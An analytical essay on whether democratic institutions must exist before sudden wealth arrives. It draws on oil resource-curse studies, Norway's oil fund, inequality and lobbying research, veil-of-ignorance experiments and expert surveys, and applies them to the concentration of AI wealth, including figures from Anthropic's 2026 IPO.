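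In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. The data cover two centuries, but oil mattered to very few countries for most of that time. No country produced $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The ratio is five to one if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

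Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster. The country-by-country graphs don't show this difference because they lack a comparison group.

Andersen and Ross think the change happened because oil profits shifted from foreign companies to governments. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large Western companies captured most of the profits from oil in non-Western countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rulers with that much income could resist the democratisation that spread through much of the authoritarian world in the 1980s and 1990s. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation without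 better data on nationalisation.

The estimated effect also depends on when the curse is assumed to begin. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, a rise of $2,618 in yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the curse starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They consider these figures too low for dictatorships, because the model averages dictatorships with democracies, where oil may have no effect. Even so, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the oil-producing countries after 1984. It also may not have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

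### Democracies that came before the money

The institutions-first view depends on a more specific result, that oil entrenches dictatorships but does not bring down established democracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that existing theory implies this. If voters can already dismiss a government and inspect its accounts, oil money arrives too late to prevent those institutions from forming, and leaders have less freedom to spend it on patronage or repression.

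To test this, they used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and classified each country in each year as a democracy or an autocracy. They then estimated how the chance of being a democracy depended on the previous year's oil or other resource income as a share of GDP, whether the country was a democracy that year, and the combination of the two. They included the combination so that the effect of this income could differ between autocracies and democracies.

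Resource dependence made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The effect on autocracies accumulates over time. If oil cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy from 2% a year to 1% (invented figures), its chance of doing so within 30 years would fall from about 45% to 26%.

This is the best statistical support for the view that the order of events matters, but it has weaknesses. Wiens and colleagues observed only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy in almost two centuries, and few of the democracies depended heavily on oil, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They note that several earlier studies reached a different conclusion about democracies. Venezuela also fits the view poorly, because it had oil and elected governments for four decades before Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998,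 began to weaken its courts and legislature.

The way these data classify democracies is a more serious problem for applying the result to AI. A "captured democracy", in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, still counts as a democracy even if owners can block every tax on their wealth. The result suggests that sudden wealth rarely ends established elections, but it cannot show whether those elections still give voters control over economic policy.

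### What happened when oil production fell

If oil money keeps dictators in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. It uses the Varieties of Democracy project's index of democracy, which combines ratings of elections, voting rights and freedom of expression and association.

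Before oil production peaked, democracy in a typical country followed the same trend as in the other oil producers. It started to rise faster as soon as production fell. After 15 years, the average score was about 9 percentage points higher than the trend predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. The gain was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points in those that peaked earlier, though the latter was not statistically significant. This fits Andersen and Ross's date for the start of the curse, but the two groups, of 14 and 22 countries, are too small for a firm comparison.

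Government revenue also fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years of the peak. Pro-democracy protests and competition in elections increased, and governments did not respond with more violence. Andersen and colleagues looked for other events that might explain the change, such as coups and wars, and found them close to the peak in 13 countries. The result held when they excluded those countries.

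The gains are relative to other oil producers. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil for ten years before the peak. Afterwards the gap stopped growing, but they remained much less democratic than those countries.

This is partly good news and partly bad for the institutions-first view. Power that had lasted for decades weakened once the income behind it shrank, so entrenchment by money need not be permanent. But geology and investment decisions reduced that income, without the public having to win a political fight first. AI models do not run out the way oil fields do. An AI company could lose its income to competitors, but AI owners as a group might keep theirs.

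### How good institutions have to be

Oil can also slow economic growth, and researchers have tried to estimate how good a country's institutions must be to prevent this. In *Institutions and the resource curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2002) assume that every entrepreneur chooses between running a business and trying to grab a share of the resource money through political influence or corruption. Institutions matter because they determine how much more a grabber gets than a producer.

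In their model, a number λ gives the producer's share of resource money relative to the grabber's. At λ = 1 both get the same, so nobody gains by grabbing. At λ = 0 grabbers take everything. Everyone keeps producing as long as

total resource money < (number of entrepreneurs) × (profit from production) × λ / (1 − λ)

If 100 entrepreneurs each earn 2 from production, a country with a λ of 0.5 can absorb up to 200 in resource money before grabbing becomes profitable, and a country with a λ of 0.8 can absorb up to 800. Once grabbing starts, each business that closes reduces demand for the others' products. Grabbing therefore spreads further than the extra money alone would justify, and more resource money makes the country poorer.

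Under the formula, whether institutions are good enough depends on the size of the windfall, so a country that has safely handled a windfall of 200 might not handle one of 2,000. This implication is worrying for AI, though Mehlum and colleagues do not discuss it.

They tested the theory with data on 87 countries and their growth from 1965 to 1990. Institutional quality is an index from 0 to 1 that covers the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. Resource abundance is the share of primary exports, such as minerals and crops, in national income in 1970. Their regression also includes initial income, investment and openness to trade. It gives

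effect of resource abundance on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is zero when institutional quality is 14.34 / 15.40, or about 0.93. Multiplying it by a country's resource share gives the estimated gain or loss:

| Country | Institutional quality | Primary exports as a share of national income, 1970 | Implied effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
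| Nigeria | 0.31 | 14% | −1.3 |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | 24% | −1.4 |
| Malaysia | 0.69 | 37% | −1.4 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | 5% | −0.2 |
| Norway | 0.96 | 10% | 0.0 |
| New Zealand | 0.97 | 18% | +0.1 |

Mehlum and colleagues count 15 of the 87 countries above the threshold. In their published data, which are rounded to two decimals, 14 countries are clearly above it and two, France and the United Kingdom, are at 0.93. The 2006 published version keeps the main conclusion that institutions are decisive.

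The threshold is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 15.40 runs from about 3 to 28. All 15 countries were also rich, and none had a resource share above 18%, so the data include no country with excellent institutions and an economy dominated by resources. Malaysia grew by 4.5% a year despite being well below the threshold.

The timing of the measurements also weakens the result as evidence about the order of events. Norway's 10% dates from 1970, a year before its oil production began, so it reflects older exports such as fish and metals. Botswana's 5% likewise precedes the diamond income that later made up 40% of its GDP. One of the institutional measures that Mehlum and colleagues use as a check dates from 1982, twelve years into the growth period it is supposed to explain, so a country's growth might have led it to improve its courts. *Constitutions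 and the resource curse* (2007) also calls measures of this kind problematic.

The study therefore shows that countries with both resources and good institutions tended to have healthy growth, but it provides only weak evidence that the institutions had to come first. The order would matter more if resource money also damaged institutions. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) consider that possibility in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* and conclude that badly governed countries would then suffer a "double resource curse".

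### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a country that established democracy before it came into sudden wealth. It had an elected parliament from 1814, governments that answered to parliament from 1884, and votes for all adult men from 1898 and for women on equal terms from 1913. It also had experience with foreign investors in natural resources. When foreign companies bought up waterfalls for hydroelectric power, parliament passed a law in 1909 under which private owners' rights would eventually revert to the state.

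The oil safeguards followed over almost forty years:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The government claims the seabed and its resources for the state |
| 1969 | Drillers find Ekofisk, the first very large oil field |
| 1971 | Production begins |
| 1972 | Parliament creates a state oil company and a separate regulator |
| 1975 | A special tax on oil profits takes effect |
| 1983 | An official committee proposes a fund to save oil income |
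| 1990 | Parliament passes a law to create the fund |
| 1996 | The government makes the first deposit |
| 2001 | A fiscal guideline limits spending to the fund's expected return, then put at 4% a year |

Norway's oil fund, its most famous safeguard, came late. It received its first money 25 years after oil production began and 13 years after a committee proposed it. During those years, Norway had a large oil industry and an increasingly rich state, and either could have blocked the fund. But Norway had democracy, a capable civil service and public ownership of the seabed before it had oil wealth. Its experience supports a modest version of the institutions-first view, in which general institutions have to exist in advance but can produce specific safeguards later.

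Norway's success alone cannot show why it fared better with oil than Nigeria did. When oil arrived, Norway was already prosperous and peaceful, with fewer than four million people, strong trade unions and little corruption. Nigeria began exporting oil two years before independence and fought a civil war within a decade of independence. Any of these differences might explain why Norway has a huge savings fund and Nigeria has had repeated coups. Norway could also have been lucky, since it built its tax system while oil prices were rising and companies were eager to stay.

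Britain makes a fairer comparison. It was also an old democracy with an experienced civil service, and it began pumping oil from the same sea in 1975. Its democracy survived, as Wiens and colleagues would expect, but successive governments spent the revenue as it arrived and created no national fund. Alaska, which is also part of an established democracy, did create one. Democratic institutions seem to have protected elections in both countries without determining who would benefit from the money. Sharing AI income widely would still require an electorate to choose it.

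### Inequality and democratic erosion

Oil studies mostly compare countries by how much oil wealth their governments receive. AI wealth would go first to private owners, often in countries that are already democracies, so research on private wealth within democracies is more relevant.

Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied cases in which elected leaders weakened the courts, legislatures or media meant to check them. They found that economic inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where and when this happened. Very unequal countries were at risk even if they were rich and had long been democracies. These findings support Bell and Korinek's claim that inequality weakens democracy.

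Democratic erosion can be unlikely even if inequality is a strong predictor of it. As a hypothetical example, if high inequality tripled the yearly risk of erosion from 0.5% to 1.5%, a very unequal democracy would still have an 86% chance of avoiding it for ten years. It is also hard to tell whether inequality causes erosion, because weak courts and corrupt governments may produce both.

Cross-country comparisons are also an uncertain guide to the effects of AI because inequality differs a great deal between countries but usually changes slowly within each one. Brazil and South Africa, for example, have been very unequal for generations. A comparison that relies heavily on such countries is weak evidence about what would happen in a fairly equal country where inequality rose steeply over ten years. The rise could be more dangerous than long-standing inequality because institutions would have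 little time to adjust, or less dangerous because people would still remember a more equal society and expect to get it back.

The findings also concern heads of government who gather power, whereas a company might block a tax and leave every court and newspaper in place. If inequality from AI led angry voters to elect a leader who gathers power, the owners of AI companies might be among the first to lose their independence, as the Russian businessmen were.

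### Whose preferences become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) looked for a less visible loss of public control over policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to US policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it.

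In an analysis that included affluent people, interest groups and average citizens together, the preferences of the first two groups predicted American policy, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Proposed changes that one in five affluent people supported became policy about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for changes that four in five supported. The American system also favours existing policy, which helps anyone trying to stop a new safeguard. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

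Critics think the study makes ordinary Americans look less powerful than they are. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same policies, so it is difficult to tell whose wishes politicians are following. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns 2015) argues that average citizens would often get the policies they want even if governments listened only to the affluent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) argues that the study's statistical method could miss average citizens' influence even if they had some.

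In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%.

Gilens and Page reasonably answer that getting what you want because richer people happen to agree is different from having power. The difference would become important if AI divided people's interests more sharply. Affluent professionals and middle-income workers might agree on most existing policies, but a tax on AI profits could set owners against almost everyone else.

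In that case, though, many affluent people might side with the majority. A household at the 90th percentile in this study earned roughly $146,000 in 2012, and most such households live on their salaries. If AI threatened the jobs of lawyers and software engineers, one of the groups that appear to influence policy most would have a reason to support redistribution. Neither Gilens and Page nor their critics measured the preferences of billionaires, because surveys reach too few of them to analyse.

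### Mergers and lobbying

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested more directly whether economic concentration leads to political spending. They matched data on US mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. They compared each merged company's spending with the merging companies' combined spending beforehand, so that adding two lobbying budgets together would not count as an increase.

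Lobbying rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher. The evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker. Some companies also set up their first in-house lobbying team or political action committee after a merger. Acemoglu's model of landowners predicts this pattern when an industry has fewer owners.

Companies choose when to merge, however, and one that expects new regulation might buy a rival and hire lobbyists for the same reason. Large mergers also need government approval, which requires some lobbying, though this does not easily explain an increase that lasts for years. More importantly, the study shows that concentrated companies spend more on trying to influence policy, but not how many bills they stopped. Gilens and Page's results on interest groups only partly fill this gap, because those groups include unions and pensioners as well as companies.

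Still, the two findings together are more relevant to AI than the oil studies. They concern private companies in an established democracy, and they show one way companies in a concentrated market could block a safeguard without attacking elections. Antitrust authorities that judge a merger only by its effect on prices would miss this possibility.

### How far the oil evidence applies to AI

Oil revenue usually reaches the state, whereas most AI revenue goes to private companies. Andersen and Ross found that the curse appeared only after governments took the money from private oil companies. The earlier period resembles the AI industry more closely, and it shows no visible effect. Someone could use this to argue that private ownership of AI is safer for democracy than public ownership.

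That argument goes too far. The companies that took the profits before the 1970s were mostly foreign, and the studies measured democracy in the countries where they drilled, not the companies' influence over governments in Washington or London. That influence would be the closer parallel for AI companies based in the United States. The oil evidence does suggest that an authoritarian government could become harder to remove if it took direct control of AI revenue. Wiens and colleagues' results give less reason for alarm about a public AI fund in a democracy, as long as voters can see and control how the government spends it.

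AI companies can also move their profits abroad more easily than oil companies can. Norway taxes oil profits at a marginal rate of 78%, and companies accept it because the oil is under the Norwegian seabed. An AI company can place its software and patents in another country and report its profits there. Governments would still have some options, because data centres are harder to move once built and a large country can tax sales to customers within its borders. But a small country trying to copy Norway's fund might have much less to tax.

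According to the theory that Wiens and colleagues use, the mobility of wealth has historically helped democracy. Rulers who needed taxes from people able to hide or move their property had to offer them a say in government. Oil revenue freed rulers from that bargain. If most taxable income came from AI, governments would have to bargain again, but with the owners of a few companies.

None of the countries in these samples had an economy that could do without most workers. The small Gulf monarchies come closest, in that they depend little on their own citizens' labour. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. Both states give their citizens generous benefits and public jobs but no power to replace the ruler. They show that a government with enough income can keep its citizens comfortable for decades without giving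 them political power. But neither country was a democracy before it became rich, so their experience cannot show that an established democracy would end up the same way.

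## Experiments on choosing rules early, and surveys of experts and the public

Laboratory experiments can show how the same people would choose rules before and after they learn who will get rich, which historical cases and cross-country data cannot. They can also test the philosopher John Rawls's idea of the "veil of ignorance", on which Carvalho bases his case for acting while the winners are still uncertain.

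### Taxes before and after people learn their rank

Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, put 336 undergraduates at Brown University in groups of 21 and asked each student to choose tax rates for the group. Members would start with between $0.11 and $100, in the same proportions as pre-tax incomes in the United States. Each student chose a tax rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for each of four ways of deciding who got what: luck, the average income of a student's home area, a general-knowledge quiz and the computer game Tetris. The group would share the proceeds equally. The experimenters would pick one student at random and apply that student's choice to everyone.

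The students first chose as outsiders, whose own pay the tax would not redistribute, and then as members of the group who did not yet know their rank. In seven of the sixteen sessions, 147 students then learned their rank and got an unexpected chance to revise their choices.

The students chose a higher average tax once they knew their rank, the opposite of what we would expect if people choose more equal rules before they know who will win. Those in the top ten places chose an average tax of 20.7%, while the others chose 83.1%.

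Overconfidence seems to explain most of the rise. Students overestimated their rank in about half of their predictions and underestimated it in 30%, so many at first chose a lower tax than would have suited them. For the three methods on which students had predicted their rank, the chosen tax rose by about 13.5 percentage points once they knew their actual rank. When Durante and colleagues accounted for expected and actual rank, the remaining rise was 4.5 points and not statistically significant.

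The veil of ignorance also had little effect on students who thought they could predict their rank. Before any results were in, those who felt very confident of coming first or second chose an average tax of 1.6%, while those who felt very confident of finishing in the last three places chose 81.9%. By the same logic, a founder or large shareholder of a leading AI company, who already expects to win, would probably not bargain today as if the outcome were unknown. Voters who wrongly expect to gain from AI might accept weak safeguards now and want stronger ones later.

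This is awkward for the institutions-first view, but the experiment gave every student the same chance of setting the tax, before and after the ranking. The view assumes that winners gain influence. To see how much that matters, let w be the chance that somebody from the top ten sets the tax after the ranks are known:

average tax = 20.7% × w + 83.1% × (1 − w)

| Chance that a top-ten student sets the tax | Average tax |
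|---|---|
| 50% | 52% |
| 61% | 45% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 21% |

The average tax over the whole experiment was about 45%. If these students had waited for the results before choosing a tax, they would have ended up with less redistribution than that only if the top ten had more than about a 61% chance of setting the rule. This is a rough calculation from published averages, and the experiment did not test it. The argument for acting early therefore depends much more on winners gaining extra influence than on people being fairer before they know their position.

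Self-interest did not explain all of the students' choices. When they chose a tax as outsiders and raising it cost them money, they gave up an average of $2.25, just over 10% of their expected pay, to reduce inequality among the others by 41%. Even after they knew the ranks, students whose earnings would have been highest with no tax chose a positive one almost a third of the time.

The order of the choices may have affected these results, as Durante and colleagues acknowledge. Students who had just chosen generously as outsiders might have wanted to look consistent or felt free to be selfish.

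### Rules for an AI assistant

A larger set of experiments gives more support to the veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, two of them preregistered, with 2,508 participants in total. Participants, whose payments depended on their decisions, belonged to groups that harvested resources with help from an AI assistant, and some members had much better positions than others. Each participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow, either raising the group's total harvest or giving priority to the worst-off members.

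Participants who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who knew it, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. In a later round, everyone learned how the assistant would affect them, which gave some people a selfish reason to switch. Those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their original principle.

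That last finding suggests that an early rule might survive partly because people who agreed to it feel bound by it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model excludes this possibility, since its elite breaks any promise once keeping it is against its interests. But the students at Brown, who had first chosen without knowing their rank, still shifted sharply towards their own interests once they learned it. So early agreement may make some people less selfish later without making most of them generous.

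The two experiments also differed in what people stood to lose. A well-placed harvester who supported the worst-off gave up an assistant's help, whereas a top-ranked student who supported a high tax gave up earnings. Owners of AI companies would face a choice more like the student's, with far more money at stake. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers who ran the harvesting studies said that results might change with other uses of AI. They also wanted the experiment repeated across more cultures, because earlier studies of the veil had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States.

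Neither experiment let the winners spend their gains on keeping or changing the rules, which is what the institutions-first camp worries about most. A closer test would pay players for a first round, let them use that money to buy extra votes or a veto, and compare rules that groups adopted before the first round with rules they tried to adopt afterwards. Even then, the stakes would be too small to show how hard people would fight over a fortune, since a student in these games stands to lose only $80.

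### How worried experts are about concentrated power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

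The experts assessed 24 risks, including "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

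| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation was also among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If the experts had spread their three choices evenly over all 24 risks, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk.

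Some of the written comments directly address timing. One expert expected established companies to squeeze out new AI developers through their control of computing power and distribution, and doubted that ordinary measures would help within five years, because they "target safety, not competition" and "Antitrust moves slowly". Another called power centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. These comments restate the institutions-first argument more than they test it. The survey had no question about whether a safeguard would work better before concentration than after it.

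The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%, and only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this risk. The category combines control with income, so experts who feared an oligarchy could give the same rating as experts who feared low wages. A loss of $100 billion also counts as a "catastrophe", which is a much lower threshold than a global collapse of democracy. Shareholders could lose that much in a bad month without any harm to elections or courts.

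The panel was pessimistic about AI in general, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers, and some of the experts had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and they disagreed more than usual about some risks, including power centralisation.

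The ranking is therefore more informative than the probabilities. A general tendency to worry would raise all 24 ratings, but it would not by itself put concentrated power near the top.

Experts also judged that the general public and AI users are the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that AI developers and governments have most of the responsibility for reducing them. For power centralisation, this means the people most exposed rely for protection partly on the companies that would gain from it.

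### What European experts want and what they expect

In a smaller study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 European policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry staff which policies they would like and which they thought likely. The two rounds of this Delphi survey ran from 16 April to 7 May and from 28 May to 18 June 2024, so the answers predate the cheap DeepSeek model that made Carvalho less sure that the leading companies were protected from competition.

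In the first round, participants could choose up to three AI risks as the most prominent for democratic societies. Twelve of the 22 (55%) chose "Concentration of power to AI companies". Ten chose disinformation, nine chose discrimination and seven chose job losses and inequality. Twelve participants chose concentrated power and the threat of regulatory capture as one of the three most important gaps in the European Union's approach to AI.

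With only 22 participants, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35% and 73%, even if they had been a random sample of European experts. The sample was also not random. The researchers invited 203 people, and only two of the 22 who answered the first round worked in industry.

Respondents rated two safeguards as more desirable than probable. On a scale from 1 to 5, new forms of citizen participation, such as citizens' panels, scored 4.1 for desirability but only 2.8 for probability. A powerful European AI Office with the resources to enforce the law scored 3.9 and 3.2. About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The panel expected safeguards to come late, but thought governments could do something about it.

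Respondents considered enforcement most important. In the second round, 84% said that sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities were important for keeping the EU's AI law effective as technology changed. They rated these resources above careful definitions and above regulatory sandboxes, which Acemoglu and Lensman recommend for a different purpose. If the respondents are right, a legislature could shorten the safeguard lag by hiring inspectors early, without rewriting the law.

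The experts were also more specific about remedies than most discussions of "AI regulation" are. Ojanen and colleagues asked how the EU's industrial policy should respond to concentrated power in the AI industry:

| Proposed response | Average agreement, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Build public AI infrastructure, such as shared computing power | 4.4 |
| Enforce stricter antitrust rules against dominant companies | 4.3 |
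| Support start-ups and smaller companies | 4.0 |
| Invest much more in open-source AI | 3.5 |
| Build up Europe's own large AI companies | 2.8 |

One participant doubted that a European giant would necessarily serve citizens better than an American one, since it would face the same competitive pressures. But the question concerned industrial policy, and its options did not include a tax on AI fortunes or a limit on political spending. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how much these experts would support the safeguards meant most directly to keep wealth from becoming political power.

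### Public concern and votes

In the NBC Exit Poll for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it will help, according to NDTV Profit. The news report does not give the exact question or the other possible answers, which matters because a forced choice between harm and help would produce a higher figure than a question that also offered "about equally" or "not sure".

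The result also does not show which harm voters had in mind. Concern grew in a year when hackers used AI in cyberattacks and people protested against data centres. Some candidates campaigned on AI's effect on inequality, but a voter who worried only about hackers or chatbots for children would have given the same answer as one who worried about extreme wealth.

Voters who are concerned about AI may still choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or party loyalty. Suppose that 66% of voters expect AI to do more harm than good, but only 3% of voters would switch from one main candidate to the other because of it. If they all switched in the same direction, the gap between the candidates would change by six percentage points. That could decide a close race, but it would not worry a politician who normally wins by twenty points. Companies that oppose a safeguard have an advantage because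 it may be the only issue they spend money on.

Local votes are better evidence that people will act on their concern. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centre construction. A person who votes for such a restriction has to accept its consequences, including any loss of local tax revenue, which exit poll respondents are not asked about. Still, these votes may reflect worries about noise, water and electricity bills, and a restriction in one city does little to limit the wealth of a company that can build elsewhere.

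Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than spending by supporters of AI. If he is right, informal power has not yet overcome formal power in this area. But Jacquez supports more regulation, and he was speaking days after several candidates who favoured it had won election.

Regulation in general is also easy to support. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received substantial help from a political group that wants light rules for AI, called for "federal guardrails". A voter could hear that phrase as a promise of strict limits on AI companies, while a company could accept it if it meant a reporting form and a voluntary test.

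In the experiment at Brown, students choosing as outsiders set an average tax of 44.7% when none of the revenue was wasted. The average was almost the same when an eighth of the revenue was lost, but fell to 36.3% when a quarter was. Students also chose a tax about 11 percentage points lower when earnings came from skill at a quiz or a game than when they came from luck. A poll on AI would therefore be more informative if it named a tax rate, estimated the cost, and included a question on whether people thought AI fortunes were earned. Opponents of a tax would raise all these points before a vote, so support measured after people had considered them would better indicate whether the tax could pass.

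## How concentrated the AI economy is, and how fast that is changing

People polled about taxing AI fortunes would also need to know how large those fortunes are. The figures are easy to misread because revenue, market value and personal wealth measure different things. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. A few weeks later, investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion, and its founders owned about a tenth of it.

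### Revenue of the leading laboratories

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and had to publish detailed accounts to do so. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) give these figures from the prospectus and its amended version:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
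|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |

The last two rows are less certain because companies may publish figures for part of a year unaudited, while auditors check the annual accounts in a US prospectus. Revenue growth has also slowed, from almost 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% in the following quarter.

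OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The Ukrainian finance site Minfin's *Anthropic обійшла OpenAI за виручкою* (2026), relaying a report by Quartz, puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at $11.6 billion, the first time Anthropic was ahead. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a Reuters source said in October that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach a rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, about $20 billion above the current rate in the Reuters report. All these OpenAI figures are unaudited.

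80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's roughly $120 trillion annual output. Amazon and Walmart, the largest companies by revenue, each take in about $700 billion a year, or 0.6%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is less than 0.06%. It would have to grow about eighteenfold to reach 1%, which would take just over four years if revenue doubled every year, and less than two if it kept growing by 47% a quarter.

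Comparing revenue with GDP also overstates companies' relative size, because GDP counts only the value each company adds, whereas revenue includes what it passes on to suppliers. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue. Cloud companies count much of that money as their own revenue.

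### Capital spending, chips and computing power

Supply is more concentrated in computing than among AI laboratories. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, a sum few governments could match. That was up from less than $250 billion in 2024, and they planned to spend much more in 2026. Data centres accounted for most of the increase, though not all of the spending was for AI.

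Industry estimates in 2025 usually put the chip designer Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chip sales above 80%. TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia but not on TSMC. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing capacity in its 2025 database of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019, and that about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States. These shares are approximate because the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total.

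Anthropic's contracts show how closely AI laboratories and their suppliers depend on each other. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google over seven to ten years, and says Anthropic must make many of its payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so its success or failure could affect both their sales and the value of their shares in it.

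Anthropic even buys computing power from rivals. In the spring of 2026 it was paying Elon Musk's company SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month to run models on the Colossus supercomputer, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $965B valuation creates 7 new AI billionaires worth $16.6B each*. A count of separate AI companies would miss these connections. If two laboratories rent from the same cloud company, that company can raise prices for both, even if they compete fiercely for customers.

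### Who owns and controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and that a private sale to other technology companies brought the total to more than $107 billion. It was the largest first sale of shares on record. Headlines gave very different values for the company, partly because the price moved and partly because some counted only existing shares while others included options and awards that could become shares:

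| | Share price | Value of existing shares | Value including options and awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Next day's close | about $89 | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

Anthropic's valuation rose steeply on any of these figures, since investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion about a year before its May 2026 funding round. But investors pay for profits they expect years from now. At the offer price, the company was worth about 22 times its yearly revenue, so its market value could fall a long way even if it lost no customers.

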